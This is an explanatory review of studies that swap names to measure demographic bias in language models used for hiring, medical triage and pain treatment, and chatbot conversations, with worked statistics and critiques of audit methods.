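The order of the applicants cannot explain the preference for women's names in Rozado's main experiment. Each CV kept its place when the names changed, so a model that always chose the first applicant would have chosen equal numbers of men and women. If a study doesn't balance the positions, an order effect could easily be mistaken for a name effect. Vohra and Ravikiran, who balanced the positions, found that being listed first improved an applicant's rank among four by 0.11 places, an effect size of 0.094. The largest effect of any group of names on rank was 0.049.

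Their study is also the broadest test of how the question's form affects current models. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and three others rated, shortlisted and ranked the same applicants. The models' shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black names than for White names, a difference that was not significant. After the researchers added 12,000 ranked hiring places, the estimated difference was 0.008 ranks, and the data ruled out a penalty of more than 0.052 ranks. The researchers allowed ties, and in most of the ranking test the applicants also differed in quality. Rozado made models choose between two comparable CVs, where a weak preference has more influence, so both sets of results can be right.

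### Summaries that another model reads

A name can also influence a hiring decision indirectly, through a model's summary of the résumé. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,073 synthetic résumés, built from the US government's descriptions of occupational tasks and paired with real job advertisements. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one male and one female name each for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans. Four older models (GPT-4o-mini and open versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen) wrote 982,656 summaries.

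The instructions required four-sentence summaries, with three sentences of facts from the résumé and a fourth explaining how the applicant's experience suited the job. They also required neutral pronouns. Almost no summary repeated the applicant's name, which kept the next reader from just reacting to the name.

On average, the names hardly changed the summaries. Average length differed between groups by less than one token, and sentiment by at most 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The factual sentences were still well supported by the résumé. Most of the variation was in the fourth sentence, which the researchers scored for subjectivity and for agency, meaning how far it presents the applicant as someone who takes initiative. In one summary for a chief executive's job, Llama wrote that an applicant with an Asian woman's name had "the ability to direct staff". When the same résumé had a Black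 man's name, Llama listed responsibilities, beginning with "staff management". The first version scored 0.08 for agency and the second scored 0.90.

To separate the effect of a name from random variation, Nghiem and colleagues ran every name twice. They set a threshold *τ* that only 5% of the differences between two runs with the same name exceeded, and calculated

R = P(|a_n − a_n′| > τ) / P(|a_n,1 − a_n,2| > τ)

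*R* is the probability of a large difference between the outputs for two names, divided by the probability of one that large between two runs with the same name. It stayed near 1 for GPT-4o-mini but was well above 1 for the three open models. Pairs involving Hispanic or Asian names were often among the most affected.

These large differences barely show up in averages because they are rare and mostly cancel out. *JobFair*, a 2024 benchmark, draws a related distinction between "level" bias, a difference in average outcomes, and "spread" bias, a difference in the variance of outcomes.

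To see whether the wording affected later decisions, Nghiem and colleagues had two models score the applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. The models read the original résumé, the full summary or only the summary's fourth sentence. The results below are for summaries by Gemma, whose fourth sentences varied most. A pair of names counts as a flip if one name scores 6 or higher and the other scores lower. If *k* of the eight names score 6 or higher, k(8 − k) of the 28 pairs are flips.

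| Scoring model | Text it read | Average gap between highest and lowest score | Gap of 2 or more | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 0.53 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fourth sentence | 0.74 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Complete summary | 0.47 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 0.35 | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence | 0.71 | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Complete summary | 0.42 | 8.3% | 4.4% |

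Some racial groups scored consistently higher than others with the résumé. That pattern disappeared or became negligible with the fourth sentence alone, but each applicant's score varied more when the name changed. Nghiem and colleagues call this a shift from directional bias to symmetric instability, which a standard audit of group averages would have recorded as an improvement.

The complete summary, which a recruiter is more likely to see than a single sentence, had a much weaker effect. It caused fewer flips than the résumé when GPT-4o-mini scored the applicants, and slightly more when Gemma scored them. But among the 10% of applicants whose fourth sentences varied most in agency, the complete summary led to gaps of 2 or more points 15.2% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the résumé.

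It is unclear how much of the instability comes from the social meaning of the names. Of the cases with a large difference between names, 72% to 88% also had a large difference between two runs with the same name. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that names mostly amplify variation in cases that were already unstable. They also report that swaps within a racial group were less likely to cause large differences than swaps across groups, and attribute this to the demographic contrast. But the man and woman in each racial group shared a surname, so a swap across groups changed more of the text. Comparing several names from the same group, each with a different surname, would separate these explanations.

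The gap between the highest and lowest score grows with the number of names, even when all the variation is random. For normally distributed scores, the expected gap is 1.1 standard deviations with two names and 2.8 with eight. *AgentFairBench* (2026) also warns against mistaking noise for bias. Every row in the table uses eight names, so the gaps can be compared with each other, but they would look smaller in an audit with two names.

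### Small gaps near a cut-off

A small difference in scores matters only if it moves an applicant across the cutoff for acceptance. Suppose applicants' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and having a name from one group lowers an applicant's score by 1 point. The table shows how many of 1,000 equally qualified applicants pass.

| Cut-off | Pass without the deduction | Pass with the deduction | Ratio |
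|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 500 | 460 | 0.92 |
| 80 | 159 | 136 | 0.86 |
| 90 | 23 | 18 | 0.79 |

The deduction excludes the most people at a cut-off of 70, the average score, because more applicants score close to it than to the other two cut-offs. The ratio between the groups' pass rates is lowest at the strictest cut-off, where it falls below the 80% that US regulators treat as a warning sign under the "four-fifths rule". The overall ratio can also fall below 80% when applicants must pass several stages. With three stages and a ratio of 92% at each, it is 78%.

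Models often reuse a few round scores, which makes the effect of a small score change less predictable. If 300 of the 1,000 applicants score exactly 75, losing 1 point excludes all 300 when the cut-off is 75 but none of them when it is 74.

A large gap in scores can also leave the shortlisting decision unchanged. In another of the extreme pairs that Roy and colleagues picked out, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored a surgeon's résumé 30 under the name Rahul Damor and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. The researchers also estimated the score that best separated the résumés each model would shortlist from those it would reject. DeepSeek's cut-off was 73, so both versions would have failed. GPT-OSS-120B had the same cut-off but gave Pooja Nadar 55 and Pooja Duraisamy 78, so only the second would have passed. MiniMax-M3's cut-off was lower, at 53. An audit of scores therefore needs to include the employer's actual rule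 for using them.

### Hiring systems in use

Most of this evidence comes from tests of general-purpose models in simulated hiring. Commercial screening software may use the same models but add its own instructions, remove personal details or combine several scores. Wilson and Caliskan wrote in 2024 that there had been no external audits of AI résumé-screening tools for racial or gender bias, largely because vendors do not give outsiders access.

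New York City has required employers to publish independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Gaebler and colleagues report that only 19 appeared in the first six months. The audits compare the pass rates of real applicants from different groups and don't swap names, so a gap could reflect bias, differences in qualifications, or both. Differences in qualifications could also hide a name effect when pass rates are equal.

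A study by Eightfold, a company that sells hiring software, illustrates the first problem. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, compared the company's model with several general-purpose ones on about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs. For GPT-4o, the racial group with the lowest pass rate passed 77% as often as the group with the highest, compared with 96% for Eightfold's model. The software had removed the candidates' names beforehand, so they cannot have caused these gaps. The gaps could come from other clues in the résumés or from real differences between the applicants.

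Courts may eventually obtain evidence that researchers cannot. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, a major vendor of screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not establish that the software discriminated.

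## Name swaps in medical tasks

Developers are building language models into software for triage (deciding how urgently each patient needs care), diagnosis, treatment advice and record-keeping. A model that reads a medical record usually receives the patient's name, because most records begin with it, and patients often sign the messages they send to a clinic. In nearly all these tasks the name should make no difference, so a patient with a broken thigh bone should get the same pain relief whether she is named Emily or Lakisha.

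*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites evidence that racial and ethnic minority patients in the United States receive less pain treatment than White patients. A model trained on text from that health system could repeat the pattern. So far, tests that change only the patient's name have found no consistent effect on models' clinical decisions, but studies that state the patient's race, sex or income have found differences more often.

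### When sex or ancestry matters

Sex affects which diagnoses are possible. *EQUITRIAGE* therefore excluded 22 of its 9,368 emergency cases from the swaps because they involved complaints such as pregnancy or prostate problems. *FairMedQA* (2025), a benchmark based on US medical licensing questions, kept 801 of 1,273 questions. It dropped those in which race or sex could change the right answer, and those that described no patient or required an image.

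Ancestry can change how likely a disease is before any test. Sickle cell disease, for example, is more common among people with African ancestry. But once doctors know that a patient is having a sickle cell crisis, ancestry is no reason to give more or less pain relief.

Even when ancestry is relevant, a name is weak evidence of it. If a name is related to a disease *D* only through ancestry *g*, then

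P(D | name) = Σ_g P(D | g) × P(g | name)

Suppose a disease affects 20 in 10,000 people of one ancestry and 2 in 10,000 of everyone else (these numbers are invented). If 60% of people with a certain name have that ancestry, the average risk for people with the name is 12.8 in 10,000, more than six times the true risk for the other 40%. If only 5% have that ancestry, the average is 2.9 in 10,000, about a seventh of the true risk for those 5%. Since most Black children in Gaddis's New York data did not have a distinctively Black name, a model relying on names would miss many patients. A doctor can ask about family history or order a blood test instead.

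Models also exaggerate real differences between groups. Zack and colleagues (2024), in The Lancet Digital Health, had GPT-4 write patient cases for various diseases. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* reports that the patient was Black in 97% of the cases for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. Newer models do this too. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* compared 36,000 cases written by o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 with US statistics for 18 conditions. At least one racial group's share was off by more than 20% in 14 of the conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1, and Black patients were usually overrepresented.

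### Tests that change only the name

Young and Matthews ran the broadest test of names in a clinical task. In their first experiment, four open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters assessed six cases of acute pain, including a kidney stone and a migraine. Each case began with an age and one of 16 names, two for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a class of painkiller. The researchers then compared each answer with the one for a White man's name.

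No difference was significant after correction for multiple testing. The largest gap in pain ratings was 0.12 points, with Google's Gemma 3 12B giving higher ratings to Hispanic women's names. Most of Gemma's differences came from one comparison name, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than his but only 0.01 points higher than those of Todd Walsh, the other White man, so an audit that used only Greg Baker would have been misleading.

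The second experiment used 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public set of clinician-written pain cases, with ten first names per group. It tested 14 models in 17 configurations, as some models were run with more than one setting, such as reasoning on and off. Pronouns also indicated the patient's sex, so only comparisons between names of the same sex isolate the effect of the name. The models decided whether to offer an opioid and at what dose, and again no difference between names remained significant after correction.

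The evidence that names and labels have little effect is much stronger for pain ratings than for opioid decisions. Across names and labels, 237 of the 238 rating differences on the Q-Pain cases were statistically equivalent to zero within a margin of a quarter of a point. For the decision to offer an opioid, showing equivalence in every comparison would have required a margin of 16 percentage points, so the tests could have missed a gap of a few points, which would matter in a large hospital.

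In the triage part of Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, ratings for Black names were 0.003 points higher than those for White names on the five-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.015 to 0.021). Their ranking test was less sensitive and could reliably detect only a difference of at least 0.23 places among four patients.

*EQUITRIAGE* seems to contradict these results. It swapped first names within the same race and sex in 9,346 emergency cases, and the urgency level changed 18.5% of the time for Gemini-3-Flash and 9.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1. When Gemini received the same 499 cases twice, with no changes, only 0.4% of its answers differed.

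However, Gemini's original answers and its name-swap answers came from different hosting services. Changing only the stated sex, or removing both name and sex, also altered 18% to 19% of answers when compared across the two services. Changing the name and sex together within one service altered only 11.7%. The switch of service could therefore explain much of the 18.5%.

DeepSeek's answers all came from one service, but the researchers did not repeat identical requests to measure its random variation. Another part of the study, which removed the name, age and sex from both versions of each case, provides an estimate. The two texts should then have been the same, yet DeepSeek gave them different urgency levels 11.9% of the time. Its 9.9% rate for name swaps is no higher, so it is not evidence of a name effect.

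### Names and labels on the same cases

Young and Matthews also ran their cases with the patient's race and sex stated outright. The table compares the two versions for the 17 configurations on the Q-Pain cases. A positive difference means a higher pain rating for Black patients than for White patients of the same sex.

| | Race and sex stated | Name and pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations with a positive difference | 15 | 12 |
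| Median difference in pain rating | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Largest difference in pain rating | +0.15 | +0.08 |
| Significant differences from White men, all groups and outcomes | 6 | 0 |

All six significant differences favoured Black patients. Four were higher pain ratings, by 0.15 to 0.17 points, and two were more frequent opioid offers, by about 10 percentage points, from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on. The correction for multiple comparisons covered seven comparisons at a time, across 51 sets with labels. Chance alone could produce a false positive in two or three of these sets, and five contained at least one significant result. None of the six differences remained significant after a correction across the whole study.

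Labels may have a slightly stronger effect than names here, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek's pain ratings for Black men were 0.14 points higher with names, about the same increase as with labels. The increase with names was not significant, but that doesn't show that the model responds differently to names and labels.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, patients' first names may have strengthened the effect of their stated sex on urgency ratings. When both the name and stated sex changed, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the female version the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the male version. When only the stated sex changed, the ratio was 1.57, though the mismatch between name and sex could also explain the smaller ratio. Random variation is unlikely to explain ratios this far from 1, because it should affect both versions equally. For chest pain, when both name and sex changed, DeepSeek rated the woman less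 urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10.

A smaller study, *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025), found that race affected models' treatment recommendations more than their diagnoses. It gave four models ten psychiatric cases, each in three versions: one without any reference to race, one that implied race, and one that described the patient as African American. The second version used a name common among Black Americans, and the third used the same name plus a label, according to TechTarget's *Racial bias evident in psychiatric recommendations by LLMs*. Two psychologists scored the 120 answers and concluded that the models often proposed worse treatment when race was implied or stated.

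Most of the examples TechTarget gives involve the race label. Claude suggested guardianship for a patient with depression only when the prompt stated the patient's race, and ChatGPT left out medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) when race was stated. But the total of 120 answers works out to only one per model, case and version. Running the same prompt again might also have added or dropped a recommendation, so we can't tell from these examples whether race or random variation caused the differences.

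### Larger studies that state the group

The best-known evidence of bias in medical models comes from studies that explicitly label patients' demographics. Omar and colleagues (2025), in Nature Medicine, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 demographic variations and collected 1.7 million answers. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that patients labelled as high-income were far more likely to be offered advanced scans than those labelled as low-income. The differences did not match what doctors would recommend. Zack and colleagues found that GPT-4 was less likely to recommend advanced imaging for Black patients. Neither result shows what would happen if the model were given only a name, particularly for income, which names rarely reveal precisely.

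The effect of demographics also depends on how clear the case is. For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 cases with stated demographics and tested ten model configurations. When the symptoms clearly indicated anorexia, the models almost always diagnosed it, regardless of the patient's demographics. When the symptoms were ambiguous, the odds of a depression diagnosis were 6.1 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and 9.6 times as high for Latino patients. A 6.1-fold increase in odds would raise a probability of 20% to about 60%. This pattern resembles the hiring results, in which names mattered most for borderline applicants. Another name-only test would therefore be more informative if it used ambiguous cases rather than textbook ones.

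For pain relief, labels sometimes produce the opposite of the disparity seen in human care. The newsletter AI-Rx describes a study of ten models and 1,000 acute pain cases in which the models recommended more or stronger opioids for patients labelled as Black. The models also rated these patients as having a higher risk of addiction, which would normally call for more caution. Young and Matthews' six significant results are in the same direction for opioids and pain.

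Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, asked ten models to invent a White patient and a Black patient, then say which was more likely to be "adherent" and which "resistant". All ten models showed stereotyped associations. However, the prompt contained no clinical facts and asked for one patient in each role, so the test was almost certain to find bias if a model had any association at all. The results do not show how the models would treat a patient with a documented illness.

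Replies to patients have received less attention. In *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation for Healthcare-Related Tasks*, Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write instructions for patients with HIV, using 100 real hospital encounters and changing only the stated race or ethnicity. Average sentiment was 0.14 or 0.15 for every group, though the advice could still have differed. No published study appears to have changed only the name in a medical record and compared a model's summaries.

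Several studies change names and demographic labels together, so they cannot separate the effects of each. Pendse and colleagues altered names, pronouns and descriptions in 97 psychiatric training cases to represent 39 groups. GPT-4o's overall accuracy did not differ significantly by race, but the model diagnosed antisocial behaviour only in patients of colour.

### What counts as an error

Name-swap studies count any consistent difference between two versions of a case as bias. The method doesn't require a correct answer, so it is useful when doctors disagree. But a model can pass by making the same mistake for everyone. In Young and Matthews' first experiment, Llama 3.2 3B gave every patient with the same symptoms the same pain rating. On the Q-Pain cases, it chose the high opioid dose in 93% to 95% of its answers, although the clinician's reference answer was always the low dose. Gemma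 3 12B chose the high dose for White men only 6% of the time. A patient's treatment would depend far more on the hospital's choice of model than on the patient's name.

A guideline or answer key can show which version is wrong. *FairMedQA* uses one to compare accuracy between groups, and according to Young and Matthews it found gaps of 3 to 19 percentage points in 12 models. Q-Pain's answer key, however, gives the same answer for all 50 cases, and Young and Matthews note that a higher dose may be appropriate for some of them.

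Comparing models with doctors is riskier because doctors' decisions may contain the bias the test is meant to find. In one emergency department study that Young and Matthews cite, 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men with similar pain scores. A model that copied those decisions perfectly would look accurate but preserve the gap.

Comparing a model's outputs with human decisions can still expose errors that a name swap misses. Measured against the nurses' triage levels in *EQUITRIAGE*, Gemini-3-Flash placed 78% of patients from the most urgent category one level too low, which is dangerous whatever the patient's name.

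At each urgency level that DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned, the hospital later admitted similar shares of women and men, with a difference of at most 1.3 percentage points. The levels were therefore about equally informative for both sexes, even though swapping name and sex tended to disadvantage women. These findings are compatible because the swap changed only 12% of answers, and some of those changes favoured women. The swap also tests whether the same patient would have received a different answer, which admission rates cannot show because they compare different groups of real patients.

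### Languages other than English

No medical study that changes only the name appears to have been published in a language other than English. Researchers have compared English and Mandarin for emergency police dispatch, but not for a clinical decision. The nearest medical evidence is *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, by stating the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication, and it more often recommended transferring patients who were uninsured.

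Young and Matthews point to PAINT as a resource for testing whether models reproduce disparities in pain assessment. PAINT is a collection of medical text in four languages, with pain and demographic annotations. In a version that varied only the names, native speakers in each country would need to confirm what the names suggest, because names chosen to signal race in the United States may signal little more than foreignness elsewhere.

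## User names and named people in conversation

In hiring and medicine, a name usually belongs to someone the model is judging, but in ordinary chatbot conversations it often belongs to the user. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) call fair treatment of the user first-person fairness, and fair treatment of people the user asks about third-person fairness, in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI's study of its own models. They argue that earlier research concentrated on third-person fairness, although people probably use chatbots more often to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

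### How a chatbot comes to know a name

The simplest way for a chatbot to learn a user's name is for the user to type it, as in a greeting or at the end of an email that needs polishing. The name can also be in a document the user shares, such as a résumé to revise, and it stays available for the rest of that conversation. Some chatbots also store names. ChatGPT's Memory feature, which is on by default, saves details about the user for later conversations. According to the 2025 conference version of the paper by Eloundou and colleagues, the most common single entry in Memory is the user's name, and ChatGPT had access to it in about 15% of the user's chats. Users can also describe themselves in a settings field called Custom Instructions. Pi, Inflection's chatbot, asks every user for a first name.

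A stored name is the least visible of these. Someone who mentioned their name once, months ago, may not know that the model receives it along with a question about statistics homework today. Turning Memory off prevents this but doesn't remove a name from an uploaded résumé.

A conversation can also involve several names. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of Lakisha, who is writing a reference letter for Emily. Lakisha's name could affect how much help she gets, and Emily's could affect how the letter describes her. The study covers only the first effect.

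Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which Muslim community members expected their names to be one of the main reasons a language model might judge them unfairly.

### Replaying real chats under different names

Most name-substitution audits use prompts written by researchers, but OpenAI was able to use messages that people had typed into ChatGPT. The researchers generated new responses to the first message of a stored chat, each time with a different name in the model's stored information about the user. They left out the later messages because those were reactions to the original response and might not make sense after a different one.

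The study covered six models and millions of chats. It used names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White American men and women. The researchers compared races within the same gender, for example Asian women's names with White women's names. They also sorted requests into 66 common tasks, such as "create resume", in nine domains. These tasks account for only about a third of all prompts, but they help show where the differences occur.

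The researchers had another language model, GPT-4o, compare the responses, both to protect users' privacy and because there were too many for people to read. They used it in three ways.

GPT-4o rated the quality of each response on nine criteria, including accuracy, clarity and tone. The ratings did not differ statistically significantly between groups of names.

Second, it tested for harmful stereotypes. GPT-4o received a request with two responses and chose one of three options: giving the first response to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, the reverse would be, or neither would. The prompt left out which response had come from which kind of name. An earlier version had included this information, and GPT-4o labelled almost any difference as harmful. When the researchers swapped the labels on the same two responses, it often called both arrangements harmful,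 which is contradictory. Hiding the groups largely solved this problem. The researchers also presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out any order effect.

Third, GPT-4o listed features more common in responses to one group, such as simpler language or a female main character. The researchers merged similar features, had GPT-4o check a large set of chats for those that remained, and then asked which of the statistically significant differences might be harmful. This method can find patterns that can't be seen in any single pair of responses, but human raters did not always agree with GPT-4o about which features were present.

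### The net rate of harmful stereotypes

The request for ECE projects shows why counting stereotyped pairs is not enough. A user in a public collection of chats asked for "5 simple projects" for ECE, which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. When the stored name was Anthony, ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time. When it was Ashley, the responses split almost evenly between the two subjects.

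Now suppose that both names produced an even split. A quarter of all pairs would still have education projects for Ashley and engineering projects for Anthony, purely by chance, and a grader might reasonably call each of those pairs a stereotype. But another quarter would have the opposite combination. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract one rate from the other. For a request *x*, the score is

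h(x) = P(stereotyped pair | x) − P(reversed pair | x)

In a stereotyped pair, each person gets the response the stereotype would assign to them, and in a reversed pair, the two responses are swapped. The overall rate, *H*, is the average of *h(x)* over requests drawn at random from real use. If names don't influence the responses, *h(x)* is zero, even if an individual pair looks stereotyped.

If responses to the ECE request split exactly evenly for Ashley, the first probability is 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475 and the second is 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025. Assuming the grader labels every such pair correctly, the score is 0.45, which equals the difference between the two names' shares of education responses, 50% and 5%. When there are only two kinds of response, the net score therefore equals the name effect.

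The example also shows the risk of relying on one prompt. When the researchers changed "5 simple projects" to "some simple projects", the two names produced the same distribution of responses. An auditor who tested only the second wording would have concluded that the name made no difference.

### What the study found

Over random English requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for the models studied. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary for the public, reports that less than 1% of the differences between responses to different names reflected a harmful stereotype. The first figure is a share of all pairs of responses, including those in which the name changed nothing of interest, while the second is a share of the differences only.

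The rate varied greatly by task and was highest for story writing, probably because the request leaves many choices open. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the study, averaged above 2% on this task, more than 20 times the overall rate. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. Stories for users with female-sounding names also had female main characters more often, which some users might like.

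Racial stereotypes generally received lower ratings than gender stereotypes. Restaurant recommendations and travel were exceptions. For example, a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name. Gender stereotypes were most common when the researchers compared White men's and women's names, and least common for Asian names.

Gender stereotypes were also much more common before reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from ratings of its answers. Across the tasks and four models that Eloundou and colleagues compared, stereotype rates were about 3 to 12 times lower in the final versions. For example, when the prompt was "What is 44:4" and the user was named Melissa, GPT-4o-mini before reinforcement learning answered that this was a ratio of adults to infants. When the user was named Anthony, it answered that this was a ratio used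 in genetic algorithms. The final version answered that 44 divided by 4 is 11 for both names. Part of the improvement may come from better interpretation of requests, since a model that interprets the prompt as division does not need clues about the user to answer it.

### How much the low rate proves

Because *H* is an average over everything people ask, it can be low even when names have large effects on a few requests. If one request in 450 behaved like the ECE example and names had no effect on any of the others, *H* would be 0.1%. Stereotypes have little chance to appear in responses to many requests, such as fixing a line of code. The rates for individual tasks are therefore more useful for judging whether a name will matter for a particular purpose.

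Even a net rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 more stereotyped pairs than reversed ones among 100 million requests.

Mistakes by the grader may make the rate too low. GPT-4o was not told which response belonged to which group, so random mistakes would be equally likely in both directions and could hide a net difference but not create one. If the grader missed half of all stereotyped pairs and half of all reversed pairs, the measured *H* would be half its true value.

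This matters most for race, because OpenAI reports that GPT-4o agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes but less often on racial and ethnic ones. If GPT-4o often failed to recognise racial stereotypes, that could partly explain why their measured rate was lower. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that gender stereotypes were rare than that racial stereotypes were even rarer.

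Vishal Mirza, an outside researcher who studies bias in AI models at New York University, also told MIT Technology Review in 2024 that the rate seemed low, and suggested that the focus on names might be the reason. Users also reveal a great deal about themselves through their dialect, choice of topics and stated background. Tonneau and colleagues' comparison of names with dialect and explicit labels supports this.

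Other researchers can't check the main result directly because the chats are private, but OpenAI published the text it uses to give its models a user's Custom Instructions so that others can run similar tests with public prompts. In the study, effects measured through Custom Instructions closely matched those measured through Memory.

The study also covers mainly English conversations and common American names, with two genders and four racial groups. It doesn't measure what happens after the response, such as whether a student given education projects loses interest in engineering.

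### Later models

OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the method had become part of its standard evaluations and would inform decisions about releasing future models. It has since published results from a narrower version of the test in several system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

In this version, the user begins with a greeting such as "Hi, I'm Ashley", the model greets the user by name, and the user then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." The test compares only men's and women's names, so it no longer covers race. It uses more than 600 requests that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o still grades the responses. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 performed on par with GPT-5.1 and within the confidence interval of the results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the test shows no clear change across these models.

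OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, repeats the test for three models, called Sol, Terra and Luna. It presents the results in a chart, without stating the values or comparing the models in the text. The measure is

harm_overall = score on the difficult requests / 10

OpenAI divides by ten because it chose requests that were about ten times as difficult as ordinary ones. A hypothetical net rate of 3% on the test would become an estimate of 0.3% for normal use.

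This conversion is rough, because the factor of ten need not be the same for every model. The test consists of requests on which GPT-4o-mini did badly. A newer model with just as much bias overall might do badly on different requests, and would then get a better score. Some of the requests probably looked worse than they were because of chance variation when OpenAI selected them, so even GPT-4o-mini would probably score better on a second run. The scores are useful for detecting that a new model has become much worse on known problems, but less useful for estimating how often ordinary users encounter a stereotype.

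More recent cards don't include the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August report on updated versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT, contains no bias evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has no section on bias, and OpenAI didn't add one when it later extended the card to cover GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and a set of always-on agents called dots. OpenAI may still run the test internally, but GPT-6 Astra's published safety results don't show whether it treats Ashley and Anthony differently. This can't be inferred from the findings for GPT-5.5, because the models were trained differently.

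### Suggestions based on a presumed culture

OpenAI's grader checked for harmful stereotypes, so it would have missed many assumptions that are wrong but not demeaning. For example, a user called Min-jun who asks what to cook tonight may get Korean recipes, even though he grew up in Toronto and wanted a quick pasta dish.

Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, measured assumptions of this kind. They used 900 names from 30 cultures and asked models for everyday suggestions, such as what to wear. Some suggestions would mention a given culture even if the model knew nothing about the user, so they subtracted the result for the same question without a name. In simplified form, the bias score for a culture *c* is

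B(c) = P(suggestion assumes c | name from c) − P(suggestion assumes c | no name)

The effects were strong for Korean and Russian names.

The baseline is important because a model that recommends kimchi to every user isn't making assumptions based on their names. But it can't separate the effect of a particular name from the effect of having any name in the prompt. Tonneau and colleagues found that adding any name can change a model's answers, and a name might generally encourage more personal or culturally specific suggestions. Counting Korean suggestions for both Korean and Russian names would show how much of the effect depends on the particular culture.

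All the outputs in this study were in English. A Korean name is informative in an English conversation because it is unusual there. The same name could have a much smaller effect in a Korean conversation, where nearly every user has a Korean name and the model would already assume a Korean setting.

### Advice about somebody else

In Salinas, Haim and Nyarko's 2024 audit, the source of the car-buying example, the user was unnamed but asked for advice about a named person. One of the questions was how much to offer a seller for a bicycle.

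In a purchase, the user and the named seller have opposite interests. If a model suggests a lower offer because the seller is called Lakisha, the user may save money at her expense, and she has no way of finding out because she isn't part of the conversation. A test of first-person fairness would not detect this effect of her name, since the user's own name has not changed and the user has received good advice.

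GPT-4 and the other models in that audit are now obsolete, so the sizes of the racial and gender gaps it found are of historical interest. The closest recent evidence is Tonneau and colleagues' experiment, in which Black and white names led to nearly equal outcomes on average. But the names in that experiment belonged to users seeking advice for themselves, so the result doesn't show that current models would suggest the same price for every seller.

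The audit's finding that a relevant number counteracted the disparity still suggests a simple precaution, which is to include such a number in the prompt. For example, a buyer asking what to offer for a bicycle could add that it "sells for about $300 second-hand". If the models had been using the name to fill in missing information, the price would leave less to fill in.

To study both roles together, researchers would have to vary the user's name and the other person's name independently. Using Lakisha and Emily in both roles would produce four versions of the reference letter. Comparing them would show whether the writer's name matters, whether the candidate's name matters, and whether a model treats a candidate differently when her name suggests the same background as the writer's.

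### Personalisation or stereotyping

People generally want a chatbot to take account of who they are. Some uses of a name are reasonable, such as addressing the user or filling in a form. People disagree about whether a model should use a name to guess things the user has not told it.

Eloundou and colleagues give arguments for and against demographic personalisation. It could make answers more useful on average. If most people called Ashley who ask about ECE are teachers, a model that uses this pattern will guess the right meaning more often. But a name does not reliably reveal a person's gender, race or background, so the model will sometimes be wrong about the individual and may reinforce a stereotype.

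An example with invented numbers shows how both arguments can be correct. Suppose that 100 users called Ashley and 100 called Anthony ask for ECE projects. Sixty of the Ashleys and ten of the Anthonys are teachers, and the rest are engineers. The table shows how many users in each group would get projects for the right subject under four policies.

| Policy | Ashley, teachers (60) | Ashley, engineers (40) | Anthony, teachers (10) | Anthony, engineers (90) | All (200) |
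|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the name and always assume engineering | 0 | 40 | 0 | 90 | 130 |
| Assume the likelier subject for each name | 60 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 150 |
| Choose at random: 50% education for Ashley, 5% for Anthony | 30 | 20 | 0.5 | 85.5 | 136 |
| Offer both subjects | 60 | 40 | 10 | 90 | 200 |

Using the name helps 20 more people overall, because it helps 60 teachers called Ashley but fails all 40 engineers called Ashley, who would have received the right answer if the model had ignored their name. This kind of personalisation gives worse answers to people who don't fit the pattern, in this example the women in engineering.

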